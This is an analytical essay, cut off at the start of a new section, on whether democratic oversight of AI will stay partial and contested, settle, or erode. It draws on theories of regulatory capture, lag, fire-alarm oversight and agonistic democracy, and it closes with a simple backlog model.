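# Is Imperfect, Contested Democratic Oversight of AI a Lasting Condition or a Passing Stage?

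## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence is the power of the public and its institutions to learn what AI developers and users do, to demand reasons for it, and to impose changes or penalties. In today's democracies that power is incomplete. Some legislatures have passed AI laws, which regulators and courts apply alongside older law on discrimination or consumer protection, and companies, campaigners and rival levels of government argue over how far any of these laws should reach. Some people think oversight is patchy because the technology is new. Others see patchy oversight as normal for a powerful industry under democratic government, and more pessimistic observers expect even the present constraints to fail. Evidence can help decide between these views, but the terms need defining first, because "oversight", "imperfect"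 and "stable" each cover several things that can change in opposite directions.

### What oversight consists of

The definition's three parts (information, justification and sanction) follow a scheme from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and defend its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

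This is stricter than the everyday sense of accountability. A company that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but nobody has held it to account until a particular body reads the report, asks questions and can attach consequences to the answers. Consultation does not count either, because it comes before a decision and passes no judgement on it. The possibility of sanctions matters more than their use, and the body that finds the fault need not be the one that punishes. An audit office, for example, exposes waste, and parliament puts pressure on the minister. Bovens was writing about people who exercise public authority, whereas a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, owes explanations only where a law, a contract or public pressure creates the duty. The three parts of accountability also need not increase together.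 As *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out, fuller reporting need not bring more debate, and more debate need not bring sanctions.

Democratic oversight of AI takes place in familiar forums. Legislatures write rules and hold hearings, regulators inspect and fine, and courts hear claims from people who say a system has harmed them. Elections affect companies only indirectly, since voters can replace the politicians who appoint regulators but not a chief executive. Journalists uncover information that nobody was required to disclose, and outside auditors examine systems that the rest of the public cannot see. These forums often work in combination. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) gives the example of robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It took individual complaints, a social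 media campaign, press coverage set off by a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission to expose the scheme's errors and illegality.

### Partial and contested

Oversight may cover only some AI systems and some of their effects. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure only disparate impact, meaning whether a tool's results put some groups at a disadvantage, and only for race and gender. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the final law covers only those that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers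 have broad discretion to decide whether theirs do.

A gap in knowledge is different. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at the developer Anthropic, with extensive access to internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions and know that they cannot check most of the evidence behind them. Conclusions published on these terms are still useful. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but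 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Enforcement can fail even where coverage and knowledge are adequate on paper. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement there starts with complaints, and applicants will seldom know to complain if the employer has decided that the law does not apply. Outsiders often find it hard to tell a failure of enforcement from a failure of knowledge. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 US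 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without leaving a public record.

"Contested" also has two meanings. People dispute particular decisions, as when an applicant challenges a score or a company appeals a fine. They also dispute the scope of oversight itself, such as whether a city should regulate hiring software at all, or whether the federal government should displace state law (called preemption in the United States). Disputes of the first kind occur in every mature legal system, and the question here concerns the second kind. Cohen and Suzor give a reason to expect many of these. Nearly everyone says AI should serve the public interest, but there is no agreed definition of it, so agreement on the phrase hides disagreement about what it requires.

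### Control comes in degrees

Oversight is rarely all or nothing, so a scale is useful. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called the Democracy Levels, modeled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It grades how much power over a decision a company, government or other authority has given to a democratic process, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

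At level 0 the authority writes the rules alone. At level 1 the assembly makes recommendations, which the authority interprets as it likes. At level 2 the assembly's rules take effect as written unless the authority amends or vetoes them under criteria it set in advance. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4 the authority also commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a given condition arises, such as the deployment of a model. At level 5 a democratic system with checks and balances decides when and how to hold these processes.

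One organisation can operate at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, a power Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, but its broader policy opinions are only advisory, at level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public in either role. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model, arguably reached level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would accept or reject the results, and level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

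The level measures how much power is transferred. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, asking among other things whether participants are representative and informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether outside watchdogs exist. A badly run process at level 3 makes bad decisions binding. It also matters who can take the power back. Cohen and Suzor note that companies usually keep control of the agenda in these exercises, and they list advisory bodies that did not last. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council disappeared after a change of owner, and Google scrapped its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members. Governments repeal statutes too, but they generally have to do it in public and by a set procedure.

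### Three senses of "stable"

Ecologists had the same trouble with the word "stability". Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, reviewed 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and concluded that the general term was useless. They replaced it with three properties: staying essentially unchanged, returning to a reference state after a disturbance, and persisting through time.

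All of these have a counterpart in oversight. Write x(t) for the level of oversight in year t, on whatever scale one has chosen.

- The level is constant if x(t) stays close to a single value.
- It keeps within a range if x(t) moves about between a floor a and a ceiling b. This is the nearest match to ecological persistence: the system goes on existing as long as it stays above the floor.
- It recovers if, after a shock such as the election of a hostile government, x(t) comes back near its earlier value within some stated time T.

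Unending dispute is hard to reconcile with a constant level of oversight, because the opposing sides would have to cancel each other out year after year. It fits the other two easily. When one government adds duties and the next removes some of them, the level rises and falls without either side winning for good. Dispute can even drive the recovery, when the people who lose from a rollback sue, campaign and vote until part of it is undone.

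Grimm and Wissel also want any claim of stability to name its variable, its reference state and its time scale. US federal rules on the government's own use of AI illustrate why the variable matters. As Gaikwad and colleagues recount, agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI uses since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a right to opt out, human review and appeal. The April 2025 memorandum that replaced it kept the inventories, appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-out. Oversight therefore looks stable when measured by the inventory requirement, but not when measured by the notice requirement, which ended after a change of administration.

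The definition of recovery also needs a minimum duration, or almost any brief improvement will qualify. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, 81.8 per cent of these returns to democracy lasted at least five years. After 1994 only 10.5 per cent did, in two countries, Mali and Malawi, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year. V-Dem, a research institute that scores countries on democracy, reports more encouraging figures on a different question, how often democracies avoid backsliding or breakdown. It finds that 54 per cent of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, and that democracy survived 22 per cent of the backsliding episodes since then, against 11 per cent over the whole period from 1900. These figures describe whole political systems, and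 a country can keep its elections while its AI regulator weakens, but the need for a minimum duration applies to AI oversight too. If one government restores a rule and the next removes it, that is evidence of volatility and only weak evidence of recovery.

### Lag and capture

Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in a technology or its harms and an institutional response able to deal with it. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) divides this delay into three parts, using AI-driven robots as the example. Observational lag is the time until a change becomes reliably visible. When mobile robots take over moving goods in a warehouse and workers go on picking and packing, employment statistics show no change because nobody loses a job, but pay, hours and the pace of work may already have shifted. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive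 response, and distributive lag is the further wait until support reaches the affected workers or regions.

With the last term widened to take in enforcement as well as help, the division works for AI generally:

total lag = time to notice + time to respond + time to deliver

The sum holds only when the stages follow one another, and Liu cautions that they do not always. Under a usefully strict definition, a response must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, release funded help or deliver material support. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Passing a law does not end all of the delay either. The EU's AI Act applies in general from August 2026, but its central duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028. A fast response can also be misleading when a regulator sees only a few deployments, because it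 may react promptly to those and miss the rest.

Oversight can last even if it lags far behind the technology. The lag becomes worrying if it keeps growing relative to the pace of the technology, so that each response addresses a generation of systems no longer in use.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To show that the narrowing of Local Law 144 between proposal and final text was capture, one would need evidence that employers or vendors brought it about and that it left the public worse off, not just that employers gained from it. Harm to the public is hard to prove when people disagree about what the public interest is. Lag and capture can leave the same gap in a rule, but more staff and better data shorten a lag and may not reduce capture.

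### Three forecasts

The persistence view is that oversight of AI will remain partial and disputed for the long term, neither becoming complete nor collapsing. In the notation above, x(t) stays between a and b.

On the settlement view, today's disputes are an early stage that ends in a mature, broadly accepted regime. *The Last Vote* (2025) lays out a phased plan whose last stage, a permanent regime that keeps adapting, begins after six years. The plan relies on self-interest, since early adopters would earn public trust and compliance would get cheaper as more firms take part. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI itself to restore real accountability instead of adding more procedure, though it warns against presenting value choices as neutral computation. Both works describe how a settlement could hold together, but as proposals they are not evidence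 that one is coming.

The erosion view also treats the present as an early stage, but one that ends with democratic institutions unable to constrain AI or those who control it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* forecasts that the economic logic behind centralised regulation will collapse as AI reaches and then exceeds human-level ability. This forecast is conditional on the US government changing minimally or not at all.

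| View | What to expect after ten years | What to expect after thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Regulators win some cases and lose others. A government cuts back rules and a later one restores part of them. Known gaps remain. | New gaps have replaced old ones. The scope of oversight is still a live issue in elections and courts. Agencies still force changes that companies resist. |
| Settlement | Quarrels over who regulates are narrowing. New governments leave the core duties alone. Audits and penalties are becoming routine. | Parties no longer campaign on the scope of oversight. Disputes concern particular cases. Coverage has few large gaps. |
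| Erosion | Rules stay on the books while inspections, penalties or access to information decline. Each recovery stops short of the last. | No public institution can extract information from the leading developers, or from a government that controls AI, or force a change on them. |

Ten years may be too short to tell persistence from settlement, because both begin with a period of dispute. The best evidence from that period comes from political turnover, when people with different aims inherit the agencies and rules. Erosion is also easy to miss because the paperwork can continue while oversight weakens, so counting statutes or completed audits would not reveal it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that reforms which make official decisions easier to review can also teach insiders how to get decisions through review. It predicts that after a change of government, more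 actions will pass every procedural check and still provoke public dispute where AI-run procedures are broader and the review criteria more settled.

The persistence view can be made to fit almost anything, because every regime has gaps and somebody is always complaining. To be worth testing, it needs upper and lower limits on what counts as imperfect, contested oversight. A fair upper limit would be settlement, meaning that core duties survive several changes of power with no serious attempt at repeal. A fair lower limit would be a decade in which no public institution made an unwilling leading developer disclose, change or pay anything of consequence.

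Whether oversight will remain imperfect is a separate question from whether that is acceptable. Someone can expect the gaps to last and still regard them as a scandal. Cohen and Suzor defend permanent contestation because it catches errors and gives excluded people a way in, but this argument does not justify weak enforcement. Gaikwad and colleagues see a danger in becoming comfortable too early, because inventories and published plans may lead the public to trust a government before the people affected have a binding way to challenge its decisions. How much imperfection is tolerable also depends on the harm that missed cases can cause. If a hiring law misses four tools in ten, some applicants are treated unfairly, but a later audit can find the pattern. If oversight missed the same share of systems able to cause a catastrophe, there might be no chance to correct the failure.

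## Why political theory expects oversight to stay incomplete

Long before anyone proposed an AI regulator, economists, political scientists and scholars of technology had argued that democracies would only partly oversee powerful industries, so the persistence view does not depend on AI being an unusual technology. They gave quite different reasons, which imply different futures for oversight. An agency may serve its industry from the start, weaken as it ages, or become strict after each scandal.

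### Knowing too little, then acting too late

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, made the best-known argument in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to choose good controls, because many harms appear only after people have built it into products and rearranged their lives around it. By then, companies and users have a stake in keeping the technology as it is. Useful control takes both knowledge and the power to act on it, so Collingridge concluded that society cannot manage a technology well at either stage.

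As it stands, the conclusion does not quite follow. Knowledge grows over the years while the power to intervene shrinks, but there may be a period with enough of both. The Collingridge dilemma is complete only if

year when the harms become clear > year when entrenched interests can block control

and that differs from one technology to another. Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer, has looked at which technologies escape. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good many that did.

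Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what its exhaust contains. Campaigners for controls often lose at first, but their case gets stronger as the number of cars or power stations grows and the pollution becomes harder to dismiss as trivial. Engineers meanwhile show that cleaner versions are affordable. Parson cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had tightened. Thousands of people a year were still dying while regulation caught up. Parson adds that this pattern counts as a success only where damage builds gradually and nothing collapses before the controls arrive.

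Nuclear power avoided Collingridge's dilemma in a different way. He thought it showed the dilemma at its worst, since engineers could not calculate the chance of a rare and complicated failure. Parson nevertheless counts nuclear power, like civil aviation, as well managed, though he excepts nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons. Control was strong despite poor knowledge because there were few sites, competent organisations ran them, designers could add multiple layers of protection, and hardly anyone in politics opposed strict safety rules as such. Governments have also had firm control over dangerous research because they fund so much of it. Biologists paused early work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, which Parson concedes may have been due to good management or luck.

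He names AI among the harder cases. It is a loose label for many capabilities, and its risks depend heavily on how people use it. A rule written for the whole category will cover harmless systems and miss harmful ones, and small technical changes can put a product outside the rule's definition, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Some parts of AI look easier to regulate. Courts already know what disparate impact in hiring is, whatever software produces it. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing resources, which keeps the number of companies small, as with nuclear reactors. But AI lacks the political agreement that existed on nuclear safety.

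Parson's remedy is to act earlier, on weaker evidence, with controls that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn. He would also give technically expert bodies more authority, including some authority to decide what the rules cover. He acknowledges that this would move power from elected institutions towards experts, which raises problems of legitimacy and accountability. The same reform could therefore shorten regulatory lag and weaken democratic oversight.

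Better knowledge may not help if somebody has an interest in misreading it. Parson recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that overfishing continues even under laws designed to stop it, because nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take and political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates. The same could happen with any uncertain risk if those who gain from optimism organise better than those who would suffer from a mistake.

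### A few large stakes against many small ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why they usually do. If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing. Each member is therefore tempted to let others pay. The temptation disappears for a member with enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign alone, that is, when

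member's share of the benefit × total benefit to the group > cost of the campaign

Suppose a rule would cost five equal-sized companies $500 million in total and save 100 million consumers $1 billion. A campaign for or against it costs $20 million. Each company would lose $100 million, so any one of them would fund the opposition by itself. The consumers together would gain twice what the companies would lose, but they do not organise because each would gain only $10 and has no reason to act.

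Olson knew that large groups do sometimes organise, for instance when an association attracts members by selling them useful services and lobbies on the side. A foundation can also pay for a campaign. Both arrangements get around the collective action problem, but they leave the public dependent on somebody who happens to have another reason to act.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this reasoning to regulation in 1971. ProMarket (2021), an online publication based at the same university, describes how he took from Olson the point that compact groups of producers organise best. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, then argued in three steps:

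1. The state can coerce, and that power is worth a great deal to an industry. It can keep out new competitors, fix prices, hold back substitute products or simply hand over money.
2. Voters have little reason to learn about any one policy, because they must judge hundreds at once through a single representative and each policy costs them little.
3. Politicians need votes and money. One who refuses ten industries faces ten well-funded campaigns for a rival, and cannot count on thanks from the many people who each saved a few dollars.

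Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries seek out their own regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was American oil import quotas. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

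Stigler's statistical evidence was modest. He found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on which states licensed occupations early, gave weak results, as Stigler said.

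In Stigler's account, regulatory agencies do not decay over time, because they serve the industry they regulate from the beginning. He thought it as pointless to criticise the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, for favouring the railways as to criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, only a change in the commission's political support would alter its behaviour.

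Such changes came within a few years. During the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished much of the entry and price regulation in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications that had supposedly protected established firms. It also passed extensive consumer and environmental rules. According to a critical anniversary essay in ProMarket, Stigler's theory struggles to explain either development and wrongly treats an industry as a single actor, when companies often fight each other over regulation. Olson's arithmetic is more reliable for explaining who lobbies than who wins.

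### Ageing, or waves of attention

An earlier theory, set out in Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), describes a life cycle for regulatory commissions. A new commission has public support and is eager to fight the industry, though the industry usually has better lawyers. Then the reformers who got the law passed move on to other causes, while the industry remains, with information the commission needs and contacts it can use to obstruct the commission's work. In maturity the commission settles into routines that the companies can accept, and in old age it protects the companies, until a scandal or emergency forces a new start.

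Part of the inspiration was an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advising a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the ICC. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would favour the railways more as it grew older. Scholars have quoted this letter for decades as proof of capture, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, but it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture.

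Anthony Downs, another economist, started from the public instead of the agency. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, he described an "issue-attention cycle". A dramatic event alarms people about a problem that experts already knew of, and they become eager to solve it. Then they realise what a solution would cost, grow bored or discouraged, and the news moves on to a newer problem. This can happen even if the original problem is as bad as ever. However, Downs noted that agencies and programmes founded at the peak of attention usually outlast it and go on having some effect.

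Weingast (1978) linked regulatory capture to public attention in a model of "political cycles". In the model, legislators serve whichever groups reward them. Producers come to dominate an agency's policy when ordinary voters stop caring about the issue, but a captured agency can recover if voters start caring again. The law professor John Coffee has described a similar regulatory cycle in finance. The rival accounts make different predictions, so evidence can distinguish between them.

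| Account | Course of oversight over time | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | Low and fairly level from the start | An agency imposes heavy costs on a well-organised industry for many years |
| Bernstein | Strong at first, weaker with age | Old agencies enforce as firmly as young ones |
| Downs and Weingast | Rises and falls with public attention | Enforcement stays the same when attention fades or returns |

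One careful study supports the last row. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer examined how the US mine safety agency responded to accidents. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that Gordon and Hafer found political leadership and public concern about mine safety affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence. The study covers only one agency, and mining disasters are hard to overlook, so the finding may not apply elsewhere.

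For AI, Bernstein's cycle supports the erosion view unless crises keep restarting it. Waves of attention fit the persistence view only if Downs was right that institutions survive after public interest fades. If legislators abolish or defund those institutions between waves, oversight has to start over each time.

### How much capture has anyone proved?

Stigler's and Bernstein's arguments both depend on capture being common, but the evidence for that is weaker than its reputation suggests. Carpenter and Moss blame the habit, which Stigler recommended, of inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits. The economist Roger Noll objected that every rule benefits someone, so this method will find beneficiaries whether or not there was capture.

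Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone claiming capture. The claimant should first state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could refute. They should then show that policy shifted away from that and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show not just that the industry had a motive, but that it deliberately worked for the shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

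Several well-known cases of alleged capture look different under this standard. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. The Minerals Management Service became a standard example of capture after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it to favor the industry and given it goals that were hard to reconcile.

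Nolan McCarty argues that in a highly technical field the regulator depends on companies for information, so its decisions may favour them even when it is trying to serve the public interest. Banning the activity or leaving it unregulated could be worse for the public. An AI agency that relied on developers' own test results would look captured to outsiders whether or not it was.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter express this as a sum, which in simplified form is

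net value of regulation = benefits − ordinary costs − loss due to capture

If a rule brings benefits of 10 at a cost of 4, and industry influence wastes another 3, the public is still better off by 3 than with no rule. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture. If the influence wastes 7, the rule does net harm, and they call the capture strong. They suspect that weak capture affects most regulation and that strong capture is rare. They compare special-interest influence to a chronic disease that is far from fatal but needs continuous management, which is close to the persistence view.

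Deregulation, the remedy that many of Stigler's followers drew from his theory, can itself result from capture. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think this is now more common than using rules to shut out competitors. Preemption is one of their examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Capture can also happen without a bargain. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, officials spend so long among industry people that they come to see the public interest as the industry does.

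The book's standard for proving capture may be too high. Wallach observes in a review that perhaps no case in history meets it without controversy. The editors, Carpenter and Moss, consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the nearest thing to a proven example, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did falls short. They accept that they may miss some real capture, but consider false accusations the bigger problem at present. A high standard suits a historian assigning blame, but a legislator designing an AI agency has to guard against capture before anyone can prove it. The case studies, mostly American, are evidence against the claim that regulation of a rich industry is bound to be worthless. They don't rule out that such regulation is weaker than it should be, and researchers have begun to test for that in AI policy.

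### Patrols and alarms

Some apparent neglect of oversight may be a sensible use of legislators' time. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) wrote *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* in response to the complaint that the US Congress hardly supervised federal agencies. They distinguished two methods. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. With a "fire alarm", they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine decisions, complain, sue and call for help, and they respond when somebody does. Patrols take up legislators' time with decisions that mostly upset nobody, while alarms leave the searching to the people with most reason to do it. A Congress that seems idle may therefore be relying on alarms, and may catch more than it would by patrolling.

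Whether it does depends on two probabilities:

share of harms caught = chance that someone notices and complains × chance that someone with power acts

Suppose half of all harmful decisions produce a complaint and half of those complaints lead to action. A complaint system then catches a quarter of harmful decisions. Inspectors who checked cases at random would have to examine a quarter of all decisions to catch as many, even if they recognised every harm they saw. Most agencies could not examine that many.

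Critics have concentrated on the second probability. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures work only if a legislator responds to the alarm, and scholars know much less about when legislators do. The political scientist Terry Moe doubted that they often would. According to the graduate-student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, he argued that members of Congress intervene when doing so wins votes, so alarms bring action against agencies in the political spotlight but not against others. Each member also has an incentive to leave the work to colleagues. Still, intervention seems to matter when it happens. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that Congress is poorly designed for oversight but that its oversight still has a significant effect on what agencies do.

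For AI, the first probability is often the bigger problem. The victims of robodebt could complain because the scheme demanded money from them. A job applicant whom a program ranks low gets an ordinary rejection or no reply, and bias shows up only when someone compares the results of many applicants. So when New York relies on complaints to enforce its hiring law, it saves money mainly by not finding violations. Dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model are even harder to detect, since employees and invited evaluators may be the only people able to notice them.

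Governments can improve alarms by requiring companies to tell people when software has judged them, protecting employees who report problems, and giving researchers access to data. These measures all make complaints more likely. But where the harm remains invisible, or would be irreversible by the time anyone saw it, the efficiency argument for alarms no longer applies and somebody has to patrol. That takes inspectors with expertise and a legal right of entry, which governments find hardest to supply as fast as AI develops.

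### Buying regulation from licensed firms

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that private firms supply regulatory services. They argue that governments cannot turn goals such as "no unlawful discrimination" into technical tests quickly enough, and that if industry writes the tests, private companies make choices that belong to the public.

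Under their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete on price and convenience, while the government checks their results and can suspend or withdraw their licences. For self-driving cars, the required outcome might be an accident rate below some threshold. A private regulator could collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour. The hope is that investors will fund such tools for profit, so that regulatory technology keeps up with AI.

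The weak premise is that governments will check results and withdraw licences. A private regulator is paid by the companies it oversees, and a lenient one will attract customers unless the licensing authority stops it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and give two cautionary examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on the company to certify its own work, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate.

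AI companies could then capture the private regulators they pay, and those regulators could capture the government that licenses them. By Olson's reasoning, the private regulators would themselves be a compact group with a strong interest in the licensing rules. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government's job could become easier, because it might watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and competitors would have a reason to report each other for cheating. This argument is persuasive for software that thousands of employers or banks use, but much less so for the few frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies cannot sustain a competitive market of regulators. Even with five companies, a regulator that offended one could lose a fifth of its possible customers.

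The second difficulty is measurement. Road accidents are frequent enough to count, but nobody can wait for a statistically useful number of biological attacks. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a testing firm's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is safe from misuse. This may well be the best available method, but it brings back Collingridge's first problem, because the experts must judge harms that have not yet happened. Regulatory markets could shorten the lag in finding technical methods but, as Hadfield and Clark say, they cannot make up for a government that does not want to regulate.

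People still have to set the outcomes through politics, by deciding how much risk is acceptable and what counts as fair treatment. They will go on disagreeing about these questions however good the tests become.

### Dispute as part of self-government

Some democratic theorists regard such disagreement as healthy. In *Polyarchy* (1971), Robert Dahl reserved the word "democracy" for a government fully responsive to all its citizens, an ideal that no country has reached. He called the regimes that come closest to it "polyarchies" and identified them by two features: most adults may take part, and opponents of the government may organise and compete against it. On this account, a country where nobody could contest the rules any more would have lost one of polyarchy's defining features.

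Chantal Mouffe goes further in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), arguing that every political agreement rests on power and excludes some alternative that people could reasonably have preferred, so discussion can never produce a consensus without losers. Under the approach she calls agonism, democratic institutions should therefore aim to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so.

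Ovadya (2024), in *Democracy as Approximation*, also argues, on more practical grounds, that neither new procedures nor new technology can fully overcome democracy's limits. Democratic ideals conflict, since a decision can't give everyone affected an equal voice and also give each person a voice in proportion to how much it affects them. Time and attention are also scarce, and each procedure limits its use of them differently. In an election, everyone gives a little attention and delegates the rest of the work, while a citizens' assembly requires much more from perhaps 40 to 500 people chosen by lot and leaves everyone else out. Ovadya thinks AI could help, for example by estimating how people would have voted on thousands of proposals they had no time to read, though biased models could distort the result.

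The combined argument is that oversight of AI will stay disputed and imperfect for as long as it stays democratic, because people disagree about values, democracy lets the losers reopen a decision, and no procedure can consider everything. The premises are sound, but they hold for every area of law, and there is now fairly little dispute in some of them. Parson noted that almost nobody in politics opposes strict safety rules for aircraft or reactors. People argue about the details. Having the right to contest a rule doesn't mean anyone will want to abolish it, so the argument is also compatible with the settlement view, if settlement means broad support for the core duties and not the end of all argument.

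This theory also does not justify most of the current gaps in AI oversight. Citizens cannot argue usefully about a risk when the company holding the evidence keeps it secret, and Dahl counted access to independent sources of information among the institutions a polyarchy needs. When a legislature passes a law after open debate and the responsible agency does not enforce it, companies that opposed the law get what they wanted without having to persuade anyone. People who value contestation for its own sake have particular reason to object, because the public may not know that the decision has been reversed and so may have no chance to contest it.

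## What formal models say about when oversight holds, cycles or fails

The theories in the last section conflict partly because each leaves something vague, such as how fast an agency weakens or how much attention is enough. A formal model expresses these quantities in equations, so readers can see which assumptions lead to which conclusions. Even simple arithmetic can show whether a gap in oversight stays the same size or keeps widening.

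### A backlog that settles, and one that does not

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that d new problems arise each year, such as harmful uses of AI that no rule covers, and that institutions resolve a share k of the existing backlog B. Then

next year's backlog = (1 − k) × B + d

The backlog stops changing when institutions resolve as many problems as arrive. That happens when kB = d, so it settles at d/k.

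| New problems each year (d) | Share resolved each year (k) | Backlog in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 10, then growing 50% a year | 0.25 | No ceiling. Starting from 40, it reaches about 157 after five years and 1,154 after ten. |

In the first row, institutions solve ten problems a year and ten new ones replace them, so the backlog could stay at 40 for a century without the system collapsing. Such a permanent gap can be stable, because the backlog shrinks back towards 40 after a shock. If a new product suddenly doubled it to 80, a quarter of the excess would disappear each year, and after five years the backlog would be below 50.

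When new problems arrive at an accelerating rate, the backlog no longer levels off. Better institutions cannot fix this by themselves, because k, the share of the backlog they clear each year, cannot exceed 1. Even if they cleared all of it every year, they would still face that year's new problems, which keep multiplying. Only slowing the growth of new problems, or preventing them from arising, would restore a ceiling on the backlog.

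The stable gap also depends on institutions doing more work when there is more to do. Suppose an agency has staff for only twelve cases a year, however many are waiting. With ten new problems a year it eventually clears its backlog, but with fourteen it keeps falling two further behind every year. The backlog doesn't settle at a steady size above zero in either case. Effort may rise with the backlog if unsolved problems lead to complaints, press coverage and larger budgets, but whether they do depends on politics.

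Nobody has good figures for d or k. Liu proposes pilot schemes in particular sectors to measure regulatory lag, and the recorded response times would help to estimate k. Problems need not multiply at the same rate as AI capabilities, which are advancing quickly. The example also treats all problems as equal, so a backlog of forty could be forty nuisances or include one catastrophe.

### Why politicians overshoot

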